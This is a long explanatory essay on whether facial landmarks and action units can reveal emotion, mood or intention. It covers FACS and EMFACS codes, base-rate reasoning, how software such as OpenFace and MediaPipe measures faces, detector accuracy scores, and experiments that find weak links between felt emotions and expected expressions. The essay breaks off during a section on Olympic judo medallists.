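# Can facial landmarks reveal mood or intention? The scientific critique of emotion recognition and what it means for AI

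## What is claimed, and what a face would have to do to support it

Facial emotion recognition uses a camera and software to infer a person's emotional state from their face. Its basic claim is that images of a face are enough to tell what the person feels. Bolder versions claim that they also reveal what the person is about to do. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the psychological evidence, collected examples of these claims. Microsoft offered programmers an "Emotion API", since withdrawn, that analyzed pictures of a face and returned a confidence score for each of several emotions. The company's website described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In the United States, the FBI and the Transportation Security Administration trained agents to detect emotions and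 intentions from the same facial signs, in the hope of stopping terrorists.

The claim conflates emotions, moods and intentions, which are different kinds of state. An emotion is an episode, such as the minute or two a driver spends angry at another driver for cutting her off. Anger is a category of such episodes, which can differ a good deal in how they feel and in what the face does. A mood lasts hours or days and need not be about anything in particular; the same driver may have been irritable since breakfast. An intention is what a person means to do, whether in the next second (brake) or as a concealed plan (follow the other car home). Someone can be angry and intend nothing, and a person with a plan may feel calm. Correctly reading someone's emotion would therefore not establish their mood or intention.

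Emotion can also be defined by what the person reports feeling (felt emotion) or by what observers say the person appears to feel (perceived emotion). A waiter at the end of a double shift may look cheerful to every table but feel wretched, and software that perfectly reproduced the diners' judgement would be wrong about how the waiter feels.

Between the camera and the verdict lie several inferences. A system that works from facial landmarks and ends with a mood or an intention has to make all of them:

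1. Image. A camera records the face as pixels.
2. Landmarks. Software places numbered points on the face, at the mouth corners or the ends of the eyebrows for instance, and stores their coordinates. From these it can compute landmark geometry, meaning distances, angles and ratios.
3. Action units. The software works out which visible movements the face has made. An action unit is one such movement, tied to a single muscle or muscle group.
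4. Emotion label. The software matches the movements to an emotion word.
5. Mood or intention. A person, or a further program, treats the label, or a run of labels over time, as a sign of a longer-lasting state or of what will happen next.

Some systems skip the third step and go from landmarks, or straight from pixels, to the emotion word. They still depend on the face carrying information about the emotion named. The first three steps are measurements that a trained person can check against the picture, but the fourth is a claim about psychology that the picture cannot confirm.

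### From Darwin to the emotion reader

Painters and dramatists catalogued expressive faces long before scientists did, but psychology inherited its catalogue from Charles Darwin's *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals*, published in November 1872. Louise Barrett (2022), who is not the Barrett of the 2019 review, explains in *Introduction to the special collection* that Darwin first planned the book as a chapter of *The Descent of Man*. He wanted to show that even the most human traits derive from animals. Whether a stranger's face reliably shows what the stranger feels is a different question.

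Darwin relied on drawings of faces by the Scottish anatomist Charles Bell and on photographs by the French physician Guillaume Duchenne, who had made people's facial muscles contract with an electric current. Barrett and colleagues argue that Darwin stipulated, rather than discovered, which face goes with which emotion. After pairing faces with emotions, he checked the pairings informally by sending descriptions of expressions to correspondents around the world and asking whether they agreed, and by showing eleven of Duchenne's photographs to 24 people.

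In the 1960s the American psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues took up the idea again. They started with a large set of photographs in which actors posed what they believed to be the expressions of nine emotions. Participants matched each photograph to a word from a short list, and the researchers kept the pictures that people matched consistently. This eliminated the poses for contempt, interest and shame, and left anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The number of emotions in this famous list therefore came from the selection of photographs rather than from a theory.

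Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) in 1978. They based it largely on the work of a Swedish anatomist, Carl-Herman Hjortsjö, who had catalogued the faces that Duchenne described. FACS is a way to record facial movements without interpreting them as emotions. Coders train for many weeks, then go through video and record numbered action units (AUs), such as AU 1 for a raised inner brow, AU 4 for a lowered brow and AU 12 for lip corners pulled up. The code "4 + 7" means a lowered brow and tightened eyelids, whether the person is angry, puzzled or facing the sun.

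The emotion labels come from a companion scheme called EMFACS, which prescribes combinations of action units for particular emotions. Barrett and colleagues list its codes for the six emotions.

| Emotion category | Prescribed action units | What the face does |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4 + 5 + 7 + 23 | Brows lowered, upper lids raised, lids tightened, lips tightened |
| Disgust | 10 | Upper lip raised |
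| Fear | 1 + 2 + 5, or 5 + 20 | Brows and upper lids raised; or upper lids raised and lips stretched |
| Happiness | 6 + 12 | Cheeks raised, lip corners pulled up |
| Sadness | 1 + 4 + 11 + 15, or 1 + 4 + 15 + 17 | Inner brows raised and drawn down together, lip corners lowered, with a deepened fold beside the nose or a raised chin |
| Surprise | 1 + 2 + 5 + 26 | Brows and upper lids raised, jaw dropped |

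The first code for fear is the same as the code for surprise, except that the jaw is closed. Under this scheme, a frightened person whose mouth falls open would be coded as surprised. Researchers also don't agree on a single list of codes. Darwin's description of sadness translates to 1 + 15 in FACS, while a list that the psychologist Dacher Keltner and colleagues published in 2019 has 1 + 4 + 6 + 15 + 17.

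A programmer can build an emotion reader by automating the coder's work and then assigning emotion words to the results. The automation is hard. Assigning the words can be as simple as using a lookup table, but that step turns a description of a face into a claim about a person's mind. Other designers train a model on photographs that people have already labelled with emotion words, which builds in much the same pairing of faces with emotions.

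### The common view and its rivals

Barrett and colleagues use "common view" for the belief that an episode of a given emotion reliably produces a particular facial configuration, and that this configuration is diagnostic of the emotion wherever it appears. A facial configuration is a set of facial movements, such as a scowl or a smile, described without saying what they mean. The common view makes it seem safe to infer emotion from a face. Barrett and colleagues describe it as what most laypeople think science supports, and as the version that computer scientists, educators and psychiatrists tend to borrow, though they do not attribute it to every scientist or layperson.

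Few emotion researchers would accept this claim as it stands. Basic emotion theory, which Ekman's work founded, makes the looser claim that the faces people make in anger vary around a typical pattern, or prototype, of furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. An angry person may also widen the mouth, or may leave the brows still. The theory attributes larger departures, such as a smile in the middle of a rage, to separate processes that modify the expression. These include display rules (learned conventions about who may show what to whom), deliberate suppression, and regional differences in expression, similar to dialects. Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who work in this tradition, wrote in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial muscle actions and every experience of an emotion.

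Critics deny that the common view is a straw man, arguing that practice lags behind such statements. Researchers who grant the variation still tend to test one configuration per emotion, and their review articles print one face beside each emotion word. Barrett and colleagues add that basic emotion theory still treats the prototype as diagnostic, much as a fingerprint identifies a person. A defender could reject the critics' comparison and hold that anger has a prototype face even though many angry people never make a face close to it. That theory could be true and still be a poor basis for a detector.

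Appraisal theories divide a facial expression into smaller elements. An appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event, for example that it is new or that it blocks a goal. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes particular appraisals as directly producing particular elements of an expression. Observers first infer the appraisals and only then choose an emotion word. On this account, a lowered brow might reflect one evaluation, which is not enough to indicate anger. Different sequences of appraisals can also lead to the same emotion, so in principle anger could have several expressions.

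Other theories depart further from the common view and predict that expression will vary with context. The best known is the theory of constructed emotion, in which anger has no default face that circumstances then distort. What a person's face does in anger depends on where they are, who else is there, what has just happened and what they are trying to achieve. Barrett and colleagues suggest that an angry person trying to get past an obstacle may scowl in one setting and smile or laugh in another. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's first author, also proposed this theory, which readers may want to bear in mind. Her co-author Ralph Adolphs, a neuroscientist, has defended a different account, in which the instances of an emotion share a function. The dispute is still open. In *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) describe scientists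 as divided 150 years after Darwin's book.

This dispute matters less than it might seem to anyone deciding whether to trust an emotion reader, though. If a display rule leads an angry person to smile, the camera records a smile, whether that smile interferes with the real expression or is simply how anger looks in that setting. The theories do suggest different remedies. Someone who believes in prototypical expressions can hope that a more sensitive instrument will detect traces of the scowl beneath the smile, while a context theorist would tell the engineer to measure the situation as well.

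### Reasoning backwards from a face

Every emotion reader, human or automatic, reasons from an effect to its supposed cause. Psychologists call this a reverse inference. Its strength is a conditional probability, written p(emotion | configuration): the probability that a person is in the emotional state, given that the face shows the configuration. For anger and a scowl it is p(anger | scowl). The forward probability, p(scowl | anger), is how likely an angry person is to scowl. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

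p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) ÷ [p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) + p(scowl | no anger) × p(no anger)]

Here p(anger) is the base rate, the share of the people under observation who are angry in the first place.

The formula makes p(anger | scowl) depend partly on how common anger is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a camera covers a station entrance and 100 people walk past, ten of them angry. Seven of the ten scowl, and so do eighteen of the other ninety, because the sun is low or the print on their phones is small. Seven of the 25 scowls belong to angry people, so p(anger | scowl) is 28%. If fifty of the 100 were angry and people in each group scowled at the same rate as before, there would be 35 angry scowls and ten others, and the probability would rise to 78%. A laboratory that makes half its participants angry is in the second situation, while a station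 on an ordinary morning is probably closer to the first.

The two directions are easy to confuse. Even the 2019 review has a diagram that labels the probability that an angry person is scowling "positive predictive value". The term actually means the probability that a scowling person is angry, which is what the user of an emotion reader needs to know.

### Four criteria

Barrett and colleagues require evidence of four things before anyone infers an emotion from a facial configuration. They hold that a scowl should be called a scowl, not an expression of anger, until there is evidence of all four.

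Reliability is the forward probability, or how often the expected configuration appears when the emotion is present. If someone pushes in at the front of a bus queue and most of the angry people behind scowl, reliability is high. If half of them stare at the pavement instead, a scowl detector will miss that half. Following earlier researchers, the review counts rates of 70 to 90% as strong evidence for the common view, 40 to 69% as moderate and 20 to 39% as weak. Much of the research tests only whether the rate is above chance, a far lower standard that a configuration can meet even if it is missing from most episodes of the emotion.

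Specificity is how rarely the configuration appears when the emotion is absent. *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, a Northeastern University news article about Barrett's research, gives the example that people may widen their eyes because they are angry or because they are surprised. The causes need not be emotions, and the review's examples for a scowl include confusion and indigestion. Reliability is worth little without specificity. Someone who scowls all day scowls every time he is angry, but you can't use his scowl to tell when he is angry.

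The review applies the same percentage bands to specificity. In the station example, reliability was 70% and specificity 80%, so both count as strong. But because only ten of the hundred people were angry, nearly three in four scowls came from someone who was not. The bands grade how well the evidence supports a theory of expression, not whether a detector is safe to use. A buyer who treated them as a safety standard would be ignoring the base rate.

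Generalizability is whether a finding holds across people, situations and cultures. For example, someone who moves abroad may have to relearn what it means when a shop assistant smiles or doesn't. Barrett and colleagues are especially concerned about whether laboratory findings hold in ordinary life, and whether findings from participants in wealthy, industrialized, Western societies hold for people in small, remote communities.

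A measure is valid if it captures the state it is said to capture. If an actress weeps on stage, the whole audience may agree that she looks grief-stricken, but their agreement is not evidence that she is sad. To establish validity, a researcher needs evidence about her state that does not depend on anyone's reading of her face. Such evidence is hard to find, which makes validity the hardest of the four criteria to meet. Barrett and colleagues observe that studies almost never address it, and their own review assesses the evidence on the other three. Researchers usually rely on somebody's judgement, whether they ask participants what they feel, ask observers, or assume that a spider frightens people when it may only make them curious.

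## How software turns a face into landmarks and muscle movements

A program has to find the face before it can place landmarks on it. The Viola–Jones detector, the standard tool before deep learning, slides a window across the picture and tests each patch for simple patterns of light and dark, such as a dark band of eyes above paler cheeks. Most current detectors are neural networks. One of them, RetinaFace, still finds faces that are partly covered, low in resolution or turned far from the camera, according to *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 167 studies. A detector returns a box around the face, and often a few points marking the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth.

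### Placing the landmarks

The best-known landmark scheme has 68 points. Seventeen run along the jaw from ear to ear, ten along the eyebrows, nine down and under the nose, twelve around the eyes and twenty around the lips. The forehead and cheeks have none. Dlib, a free software library, places these points in two dimensions. MediaPipe, a toolkit from Google, lays a mesh of 468 points over the whole face and estimates the depth of each one. It also computes 52 blendshapes, which are numbers for how far the face has moved towards a set shape, such as an open jaw. Animators use them to move cartoon faces. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) presents a face-analysis toolkit that includes both schemes, so the dense mesh has not replaced the 68 points.

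*OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes how a neural network can place facial landmarks. OpenFace is a free toolkit that many researchers use to measure faces. For each landmark, the network produces a heatmap, a grid over the image in which each cell holds the probability that the landmark lies there. The landmark's coordinates are the average of the cells' positions, weighted by those probabilities. If the left mouth corner has a probability of 0.5 at column 120, 0.3 at column 121 and 0.2 at column 122, its horizontal coordinate is 120.7.

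The network learns from photographs on which people have marked the points by hand. Two people will agree closely on the position of a mouth corner, but a point halfway along the jaw could slide a little in either direction without being clearly wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore train the network with a rule that penalizes errors less along the direction where the correct position is ambiguous.

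The usual score for landmark placement is the normalized mean error (NME):

NME = (1/N) × Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − gᵢ‖ ÷ d

N is the number of landmarks, pᵢ is the software's position for landmark i, gᵢ is the human annotator's position for it, and d is the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. Dividing by d makes errors on large and small faces comparable. On 300W, a set of photographs with 68 points per face, Hu and colleagues report an error of 2.87% for OpenFace 3.0 and 5.20% for OpenFace 2.0. On WFLW, which has 98 points per face and deliberately includes turned, covered and blurred faces, the errors are 4.02% and 7.11%. If the eye corners are 100 pixels apart, an error of 2.87% means the software's landmarks are on average about three pixels from the annotator's.

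### Lining up the face and measuring it

The same smile produces different coordinates if the person leans closer or tilts their head. Alignment removes these differences by moving, turning and resizing every face to a standard position. If the outer eye corners are at (100, 200) and (180, 260), they are 80 pixels apart horizontally and 60 vertically, so the line between them is 100 pixels long and tilts by about 37 degrees. The software turns all the landmarks back by 37 degrees and divides every coordinate by 100, which leaves the eye corners level and one unit apart. The *Supplemental Material* to the 2019 review defines shape as the geometry that remains once position, scale and rotation are removed.

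A programmer can use the aligned points to compute any distance, angle or ratio, such as how far apart the eyelids are or the angle at a mouth corner. These numbers are precise but can be hard to interpret, as two invented cases show.

A program might detect smiles by dividing the width of the mouth by the distance between the eyes. Ana's ratio is 0.60 at rest and 0.75 when she smiles. Ben has a wider mouth, and his ratio is 0.75 at rest. Given one frame of each person, the program gets the same number for Ana's smile and Ben's resting face, so any threshold low enough to catch her smile will also flag him.

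The obvious remedy is to compare each person with their own neutral face. By that measure, Ana's ratio has risen by a quarter and Ben's has not changed. The *Supplemental Material* describes a method that tracks how points on the face appear to move away from a neutral picture. In laboratory conditions, its accuracy is above 80% with a generic neutral face and above 90% with the person's own. But this requires a neutral picture of each person, which a camera at a station entrance does not have for the people walking past. With a longer video, a program could treat the person's most typical expression as neutral, but it would then classify a shop assistant who smiled through the whole clip as expressionless.

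Even with a good baseline, two people's measurements are not equivalent. People differ in facial muscle strength, skin and bone structure, and some lack certain small muscles. According to the *Supplemental Material*, one person's muscles would produce different-looking movements if transplanted into another person's face.

The second case concerns the camera angle. A woman facing the camera has a brow height (the vertical distance from eye to eyebrow) of 0.20 times her eye distance. She turns her head 30 degrees to look at a screen beside her, without moving a muscle in her face. From the camera's position, the distance between her eyes shrinks by a factor of cos 30°, or about 0.87. Her brow height is vertical, so it hardly changes. The ratio becomes

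0.20 ÷ cos 30° = 0.20 ÷ 0.866 ≈ 0.23

which looks like a raised brow. On a face whose eye corners are 100 pixels apart from the front, the apparent lift is worth about three pixels. That is also roughly the average landmark error on 300W, so a slightly raised brow, a turned head and a misplaced point can all produce the same reading. Ana's mouth ratio would survive the turn better, because the mouth and the eye distance would shrink together.

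The alignment described above can't correct this, because it only rotates the picture within its own plane. Software that estimates the head's position in three dimensions can multiply the ratio by the cosine of the estimated angle, but any error in that angle affects the corrected ratio. If the software estimates the turn at 20 degrees instead of 30, the ratio comes out at 0.217, and more than half of the false lift remains.

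Landmark geometry also leaves out much of what a person would see in the same face. Forehead furrows and crow's feet lie between the 68 points. The *Supplemental Material* names two action units that cause no easily detectable change of shape: AU 11, which deepens the fold beside the nose and is part of one of the two prescribed codes for sadness, and AU 14, which makes a dimple. Landmarks don't capture blushing or the faint changes in skin colour that some systems use to estimate pulse. A single frame also lacks timing, so closed eyes in a photograph could mean a blink or sleep. A second of video would show which.

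Speech also affects the measurements. Photographers ask people to say "cheese" because the vowel widens the mouth, and saying "three" in a meeting has the same effect. Talking also opens the jaw repeatedly, which could change the label under the EMFACS codes from fear to surprise in mid-sentence.

### Estimating action units

Designers recover some of the lost information by also analyzing the image's pixels. OpenFace 2.0 combines landmark geometry with a description of texture. For each small patch of the aligned face, it records how strongly brightness changes and in which directions. A furrow between the brows, for example, adds edges that a smooth forehead lacks. A classifier trained on video labelled by human FACS coders then uses the geometry and texture to detect each action unit. OpenFace 3.0 uses a neural network to extract features from the image and adds the landmark coordinates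 to them. Most current expression-recognition systems also work from the image, with or without landmarks.

The labelled video comes from few people. According to *UAU-Net* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, the two standard collections are BP4D, with about 140,000 labelled frames from 41 people, and DISFA, with 130,815 frames from 27 people who were watching online videos. The frame counts overstate the variety in the collections, since neighbouring frames of one face are almost identical. The labels are also imperfect. Barrett and colleagues put the reliability of expert coders at around .80 for individual action units, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

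Facial muscles rarely move alone. It is hard, for example, to raise only the outer corners of the eyebrows. Detectors use these links between movements. OpenFace 3.0 adjusts its estimate for each action unit based on the others, which can help with faint movements. But a movement it reports may partly reflect which movements usually occur with the obvious ones.

When a user asks for both action units and an expression label, OpenAHBU can use its own guess at the expression, such as happiness, to revise the action units. Wu and colleagues tried several kinds of supporting information and found that this one improved action-unit detection most, by 1.56%. The gain is useful to someone who only wants a record of movements, but inferring emotion from those movements is then circular, because an emotion word has already influenced the measurement. Human coders face a similar problem with EMFACS,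 in which they look for a whole prescribed configuration instead of scoring each movement separately. The *Supplemental Material* describes EMFACS as less reliable than FACS because this encourages coders to interpret the face while they are describing it.

### What OpenFace reports

Baltrušaitis, Robinson and Morency, in *OpenFace*, presented the original toolkit in 2016 as the first open-source tool to offer landmarks, head position, action units and direction of gaze together. For a video, it writes a table with one row per frame. The main columns, most of which appear in OpenFace's *Output Format*, a page of its documentation, are these:

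| Columns | What they hold |
|---|---|
| frame, timestamp | Which picture in the video, and its time |
| confidence, success | How dependable the face tracking is in this frame, and whether it worked |
| gaze_0_x to gaze_1_z | The direction in which each eye points |
| pose_Tx to pose_Rz | The position and rotation of the head |
| x_0, x_1 and so on; y_0, y_1 and so on | The coordinates of the landmarks |
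| AU01_c, AU12_c and so on | Whether an action unit is present |
| AU01_r, AU12_r and so on | How strong it is, from 0 to 5 |

A value of 0.98 in the confidence column indicates how well the software tracked the face, not how sure anyone should be about the person's emotion.

OpenFace's documentation page *Action Units* lists 18 units that the tool recognizes. They include every unit in the EMFACS codes for the six emotions except AU 11, so a user could label each frame that has both AU 6 and AU 12 "happy". OpenFace 2.0 left that step to its users. OpenFace 3.0, the newest version, adds its own label, either neutral or one of seven emotion words. The label comes from a part of the network that its designers trained on photographs with emotion labels, not from a list of action units. The output therefore includes both a measurement and a psychological claim.

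### How accurate the detectors are

By 2019, automated coding was accurate on ideal laboratory pictures, where faces were posed, frontal, well lit and unobstructed. In their review that year, Barrett and colleagues reported about 99% agreement with expert coders when researchers trained and tested an algorithm on the same collection of pictures, and about 90% when they tested it on a different collection.

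Everyday pictures were much harder. *EmotioNet Challenge* (Benitez-Quiroz, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2017) reports a competition to detect 11 action units in photographs taken outside the laboratory. The organizers gave competitors 950,000 training images that an algorithm had labelled with about 81% accuracy, and a further 25,000 that experts had labelled by hand, but withheld the test images. Thirty-eight groups registered, but only four entries for action units arrived before the deadline. The 2019 review incorrectly describes the result as a test of 38 algorithms.

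The winning entry had an accuracy of 82.2%. A standard neural network that the organizers ran for comparison reached 82.8%, yet it was a much worse detector. Accuracy counts every correct answer, including the easy ones. If six pictures in a hundred show a lowered brow, a program that never reports one is right 94% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, which combines precision (P, the share of reported movements that are really there) with recall (R, the share of real movements that the program reports):

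F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A program that never reports a lowered brow finds none of the real ones, so its recall and F1 are both zero. In the challenge, the winner's F1 was 0.64 and the standard network's was 0.39. A score of 0.64 could mean that 64% of the movements a program reported were real and that it found 64% of the real ones. Shrinking the pictures to a quarter of their size or covering small parts of the face made little difference to the leading entries, but scores generally fell as faces turned away from the camera.

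Later scores for OpenFace 3.0 vary between papers. Hu and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.60 on DISFA and 0.62 on BP4D for one version of the tool. In the same comparison, OpenFace 2.0 scored 0.50 and 0.53, and the best specialized detector scored 0.66 on both. When Wu and colleagues ran the available toolkits themselves in 2026, OpenFace 3.0 scored 0.73 on DISFA but only 0.28 on BP4D. The two teams may have divided the data differently or run different versions of the tool. Either paper alone would give a buyer a poor idea of what the tool can do.

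Wu and colleagues' own detector scored between 0.30 and 0.77 on six collections, with an average of 0.55. The best average among the older toolkits was 0.40, but Wu and colleagues had an advantage because they had trained their detector on other parts of the same collections. It scored highest on everyday photographs and lowest on a laboratory collection, so laboratory pictures are no longer reliably easier. The collections also differ in which action units they label and how often each one occurs, and both affect F1. The difference between the 2017 score and a 2026 score is therefore not a measure of progress.

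Progress is hard to see even within one collection. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) gathered published results on BP4D+, a larger relative of BP4D. The average F1 scores of 17 detectors from 2021 to 2026 ranged from 0.627 to 0.668. The researchers then trained one ordinary network repeatedly, changing only which people were in the training and test sets. The F1 for a single action unit varied by ±0.065 on average, more than the spread of published scores. They conclude that the ranking of recent detectors may be largely due to luck. The comparison probably overstates the point, because an average over twelve action units should vary less than the score for one, but it still makes small claimed improvements hard to trust.

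The averages also conceal large differences between movements. Hinduja and colleagues trained a detector on four collections and tested it on a fifth that it had never seen, then repeated this with each collection left out in turn. GFT shows people in a group, and UNBC shows people with shoulder pain. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Action unit | BP4D | BP4D+ | DISFA | GFT | UNBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
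| 1, inner brow raised | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.22 | not labelled |
| 4, brows lowered | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 6, cheeks raised | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 12, lip corners pulled up | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

The detector is fairly good at detecting the two components of a smile, AU 6 and AU 12, but not the brow movements AU 1 and AU 4. AU 4 is part of the prescribed face for anger, and AU 1 is part of the faces for fear, sadness and surprise, so a tool that detects smiles well may be poor at detecting the movements that a security agency or an employer would care about. The researchers tested only one detector this way, and others might do better.

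Some of the failure comes from the cut-off rather than from the detector's ability to distinguish faces with a movement from faces without it. The detector gives each frame a score between 0 and 1, and Hinduja and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a movement. In the pain videos, the F1 for raised cheeks was only 0.42. Yet a randomly chosen frame with raised cheeks would score higher than a randomly chosen frame without them about 84% of the time. A better cut-off could recover part of the loss, but choosing one requires hand-coded examples from the new setting, and a call centre that has just installed a camera is unlikely to have them.

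### If the measurement were perfect

Better detectors may remove most of these errors. But even a perfect detector would only match an ideal FACS coder, who records movements without interpreting them.

Facial electromyography is more sensitive than any camera. Researchers attach electrodes to the face and record the electrical activity of the muscles, including contractions too small to see. The *Supplemental Material* reports that patterns of this activity reliably distinguish pleasant from unpleasant states, but not one emotion category from another. Most studies record only a few muscles, so a fuller recording might do better. Researchers could establish even the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant only by comparing the recordings with separate evidence about the state each person was in.

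*The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop* (Shen, 2026) describes an installation, shown in London in 2026, that deliberately leaves out that evidence. The installation uses MediaPipe to measure the viewer's smile and compares the result with a threshold the artist set by hand. One display shows a percentage followed by the word "Happy". The percentage is the software's confidence that a person is in the picture, and Shen added the word. A commercial emotion reader uses far more computation to produce its label, but even an exact measurement of Ana's smile would give only its width, strength and starting time. To infer happiness from these, the designers would need to know how often people smile when they are happy and how often they smile when they are not.

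## How often people in an emotional state make the expected face

Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied how often people in an emotional state make the expected face, but they have mostly neglected how often people make the same face without the emotion. Their main method is the production experiment, in which they try to put people into an emotional state and record their facial movements.

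### Inducing an emotion and checking that it is there

*Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013), a review of laboratory experiments, traces their design to work that the psychologist Carney Landis published in 1924. The researcher induces an emotion, perhaps with a film clip, an insult or a foul smell, and checks that the induction worked, usually by asking participants what they felt. Trained coders score the facial movements from video, or electrodes record muscle activity. The researcher then calculates how closely the expected face and the reported emotion go together.

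Suppose 40 people watch a film of an operation, 30 report disgust, and nine of those 30 raise their upper lips. The rate of co-occurrence is 30%. If everyone also rates their disgust from 0 to 7, the researcher can correlate the ratings with the strength of the lip movement. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two measures have no linear relationship and 1 means they rise together perfectly. She can correlate across people, to see whether the most disgusted participants raise their lips the most, or within one person, to see whether his lip rises further at pictures he finds more disgusting. Reisenzein and colleagues regard the within-person correlation as the most informative figure. Its advantage is that it compares a man with a stiff face only with himself.

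The weak point of these studies is establishing what participants feel, because no instrument can confirm that someone is angry. Barrett and colleagues report that blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and that it also rises in other emotions. In brain scans, patterns of activity that separate anger from fear in one experiment fail to reappear in the next. So researchers usually rely on what participants say they feel. Participants then have to notice the feeling, find the right word for it and be willing to say it, and people with a condition called alexithymia can't put their emotions into words at all.

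Memory can add to the difficulty. *More than just smiling*, a 2026 study of 22 positive emotions, asked people to recall an occasion when they had felt each one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt the emotion during the recall and how strongly they had felt it at the time.

Barrett and colleagues point out the irony that to test whether anyone can infer an emotion from a face, a researcher must first infer the emotion from something else. A low rate of scowling among people counted as angry might therefore mean that angry people seldom scowl, or that some of those people were not angry. Misjudging the emotion can also make the link between face and emotion look stronger than it is, for instance if a participant who notices herself grinning decides she must have been amused.

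### Thirteen times in a hundred

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*, pooled studies of the facial expressions people produce when they feel happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear or surprise. In studies that used FACS to look for the full expected configuration, people showed it an average of 13% of the time. The average rose to 23% when the analysis also included partial configurations and other coding systems. The intensity of the reported emotion and that of the expected face had an average correlation of .30. The association was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

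By the percentage bands that Barrett and colleagues use, .13 is too low to count even as weak evidence of reliability, and .23 is near the bottom of the weak band. The figures were fairly similar in an earlier round of the same project, which the 2019 review relied on. That round covered 47 studies with 3,599 participants and found an average rate of .19 and an average correlation of .32.

If anger and scowling both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of .30, about 60% of people who scowl more than average are also angrier than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation does not mean that 30% of angry people scowl.

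Durán and Fernández-Dols also found that the results varied between samples by more than chance would explain. No single rate, then, holds for all people and situations, and the separate experiments are worth looking at. These are some of the results that Reisenzein and colleagues collected:

| Emotion | What happened to the participants | How many made the expected movements |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | They heard a joke | 57% smiled; 23% smiled with raised cheeks |
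| Amusement | The experimenter clowned about | 100% smiled with raised cheeks |
| Surprise | Enemies suddenly appeared in a computer game | 53% opened their mouths, 21% raised their brows, 11% widened their eyes |
| Disgust | They watched a film of a workshop accident | 37% wrinkled the nose, raised the upper lip or both |
| Fear | They watched a frightening film | None made the full face; 18% made at least one part of it |
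| Fear | Highly distressed spider phobics approached a spider | 33% made at least one part of the face |
| Anger | Another player cheated schoolchildren out of a prize | 4% |

Amusement is the exception, with within-person correlations with smiling of between .56 and .73 in seven studies. The only available correlation for surprise was .46, and the video studies of disgust found .20 to .35. The evidence is thinnest for anger and fear, the emotions a security agency would most like to detect. The review had only one experiment on them, from 1980, in which people imagined upsetting scenes with electrodes on their faces. The correlations were .19 for anger and about .1 for fear. One study of sadness found a correlation of .74, but it made people sad by showing them a film of a woman crying, and they may have been copying her.

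The experiments also show that the same facial movement can accompany several emotions. A lowered brow (AU 4) is the most common movement in sadness, anger and fear. It is also common in disgust, and some surprising events produce it as often as they produce raised brows. Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that it may accompany something these states share, such as an unpleasant feeling, a frustrated goal or mental effort.

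More recent studies that used software instead of human coders show the same split between joy and other emotions. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025) put speakers in video calls into angry, joyful and sad conditions. The speakers reported the intended emotions, but their facial scores for anger and sadness did not differ between conditions. Their joy scores did differ, but were no higher in the joyful condition than in the angry one. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, a 2026 study of people watching videos, found that facial scores correlated strongly with self-rated joy but not significantly with self-rated sadness. The researchers think the sad films may have moved people's faces too little for the software to detect, and suggest trying stronger ones.

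### Weak feelings and hidden faces

A defender of prototypical expressions could reply that the emotions in the laboratory may have been too weak to show on the face, or that the participants may have hidden them.

Reisenzein and colleagues accept that both things happen, but doubt that they explain the general pattern. If weak emotion were the problem, electrodes should pick up what video misses, but the correlations between face and feeling are usually lower with electrodes than with video. Moderate amusement already makes people smile, so weak emotion could explain the pattern only if every other emotion had to be much stronger before it showed. Researchers who tested directly whether face and feeling converge as the feeling grows found that they do for amusement, but not for surprise or sadness.

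Amused people smile more in company than alone, and surprised people show no more surprise alone than in company. Hiding therefore does not seem to explain why the expected face is often missing, since people who hide their feelings should show more when nobody is watching. In one experiment, participants left the laboratory and found themselves in a strange room that had not been there before. Each part of the expected face for surprise appeared in only a fifth to a third of them. Except when they are amused, the faces of participants who are alone rarely match their feelings closely.

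An emotion might reach the face only when some further condition is present. Reisenzein and colleagues call this condition "factor X" and describe the search for it in studies of surprise. Researchers tried making the event more complex, longer, more novel or more relevant to the person's goals, but none of these proved to be the missing condition. The reviewers add that no rival theory explains the whole pattern of results either, which is partly why many researchers have kept the old theory.

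### Winners who did not smile

Sport lets researchers study strong emotions without staging them. *The Thrill of Victory and the Agony of Defeat* (Matsumoto and Willingham, 2006) studied photographs of judo medallists taken just after their matches at the 2004 Athens Olympics. Of 40 fighters who had just won a medal match, 29 (73%) showed a Duchenne smile, which raises both the cheeks and the lip corners (AU 6 + 12). Many researchers treat this as the "genuine" smile of happiness, although people can produce it on purpose when they are not happy. A rate of 73% would be strong evidence for the common view.

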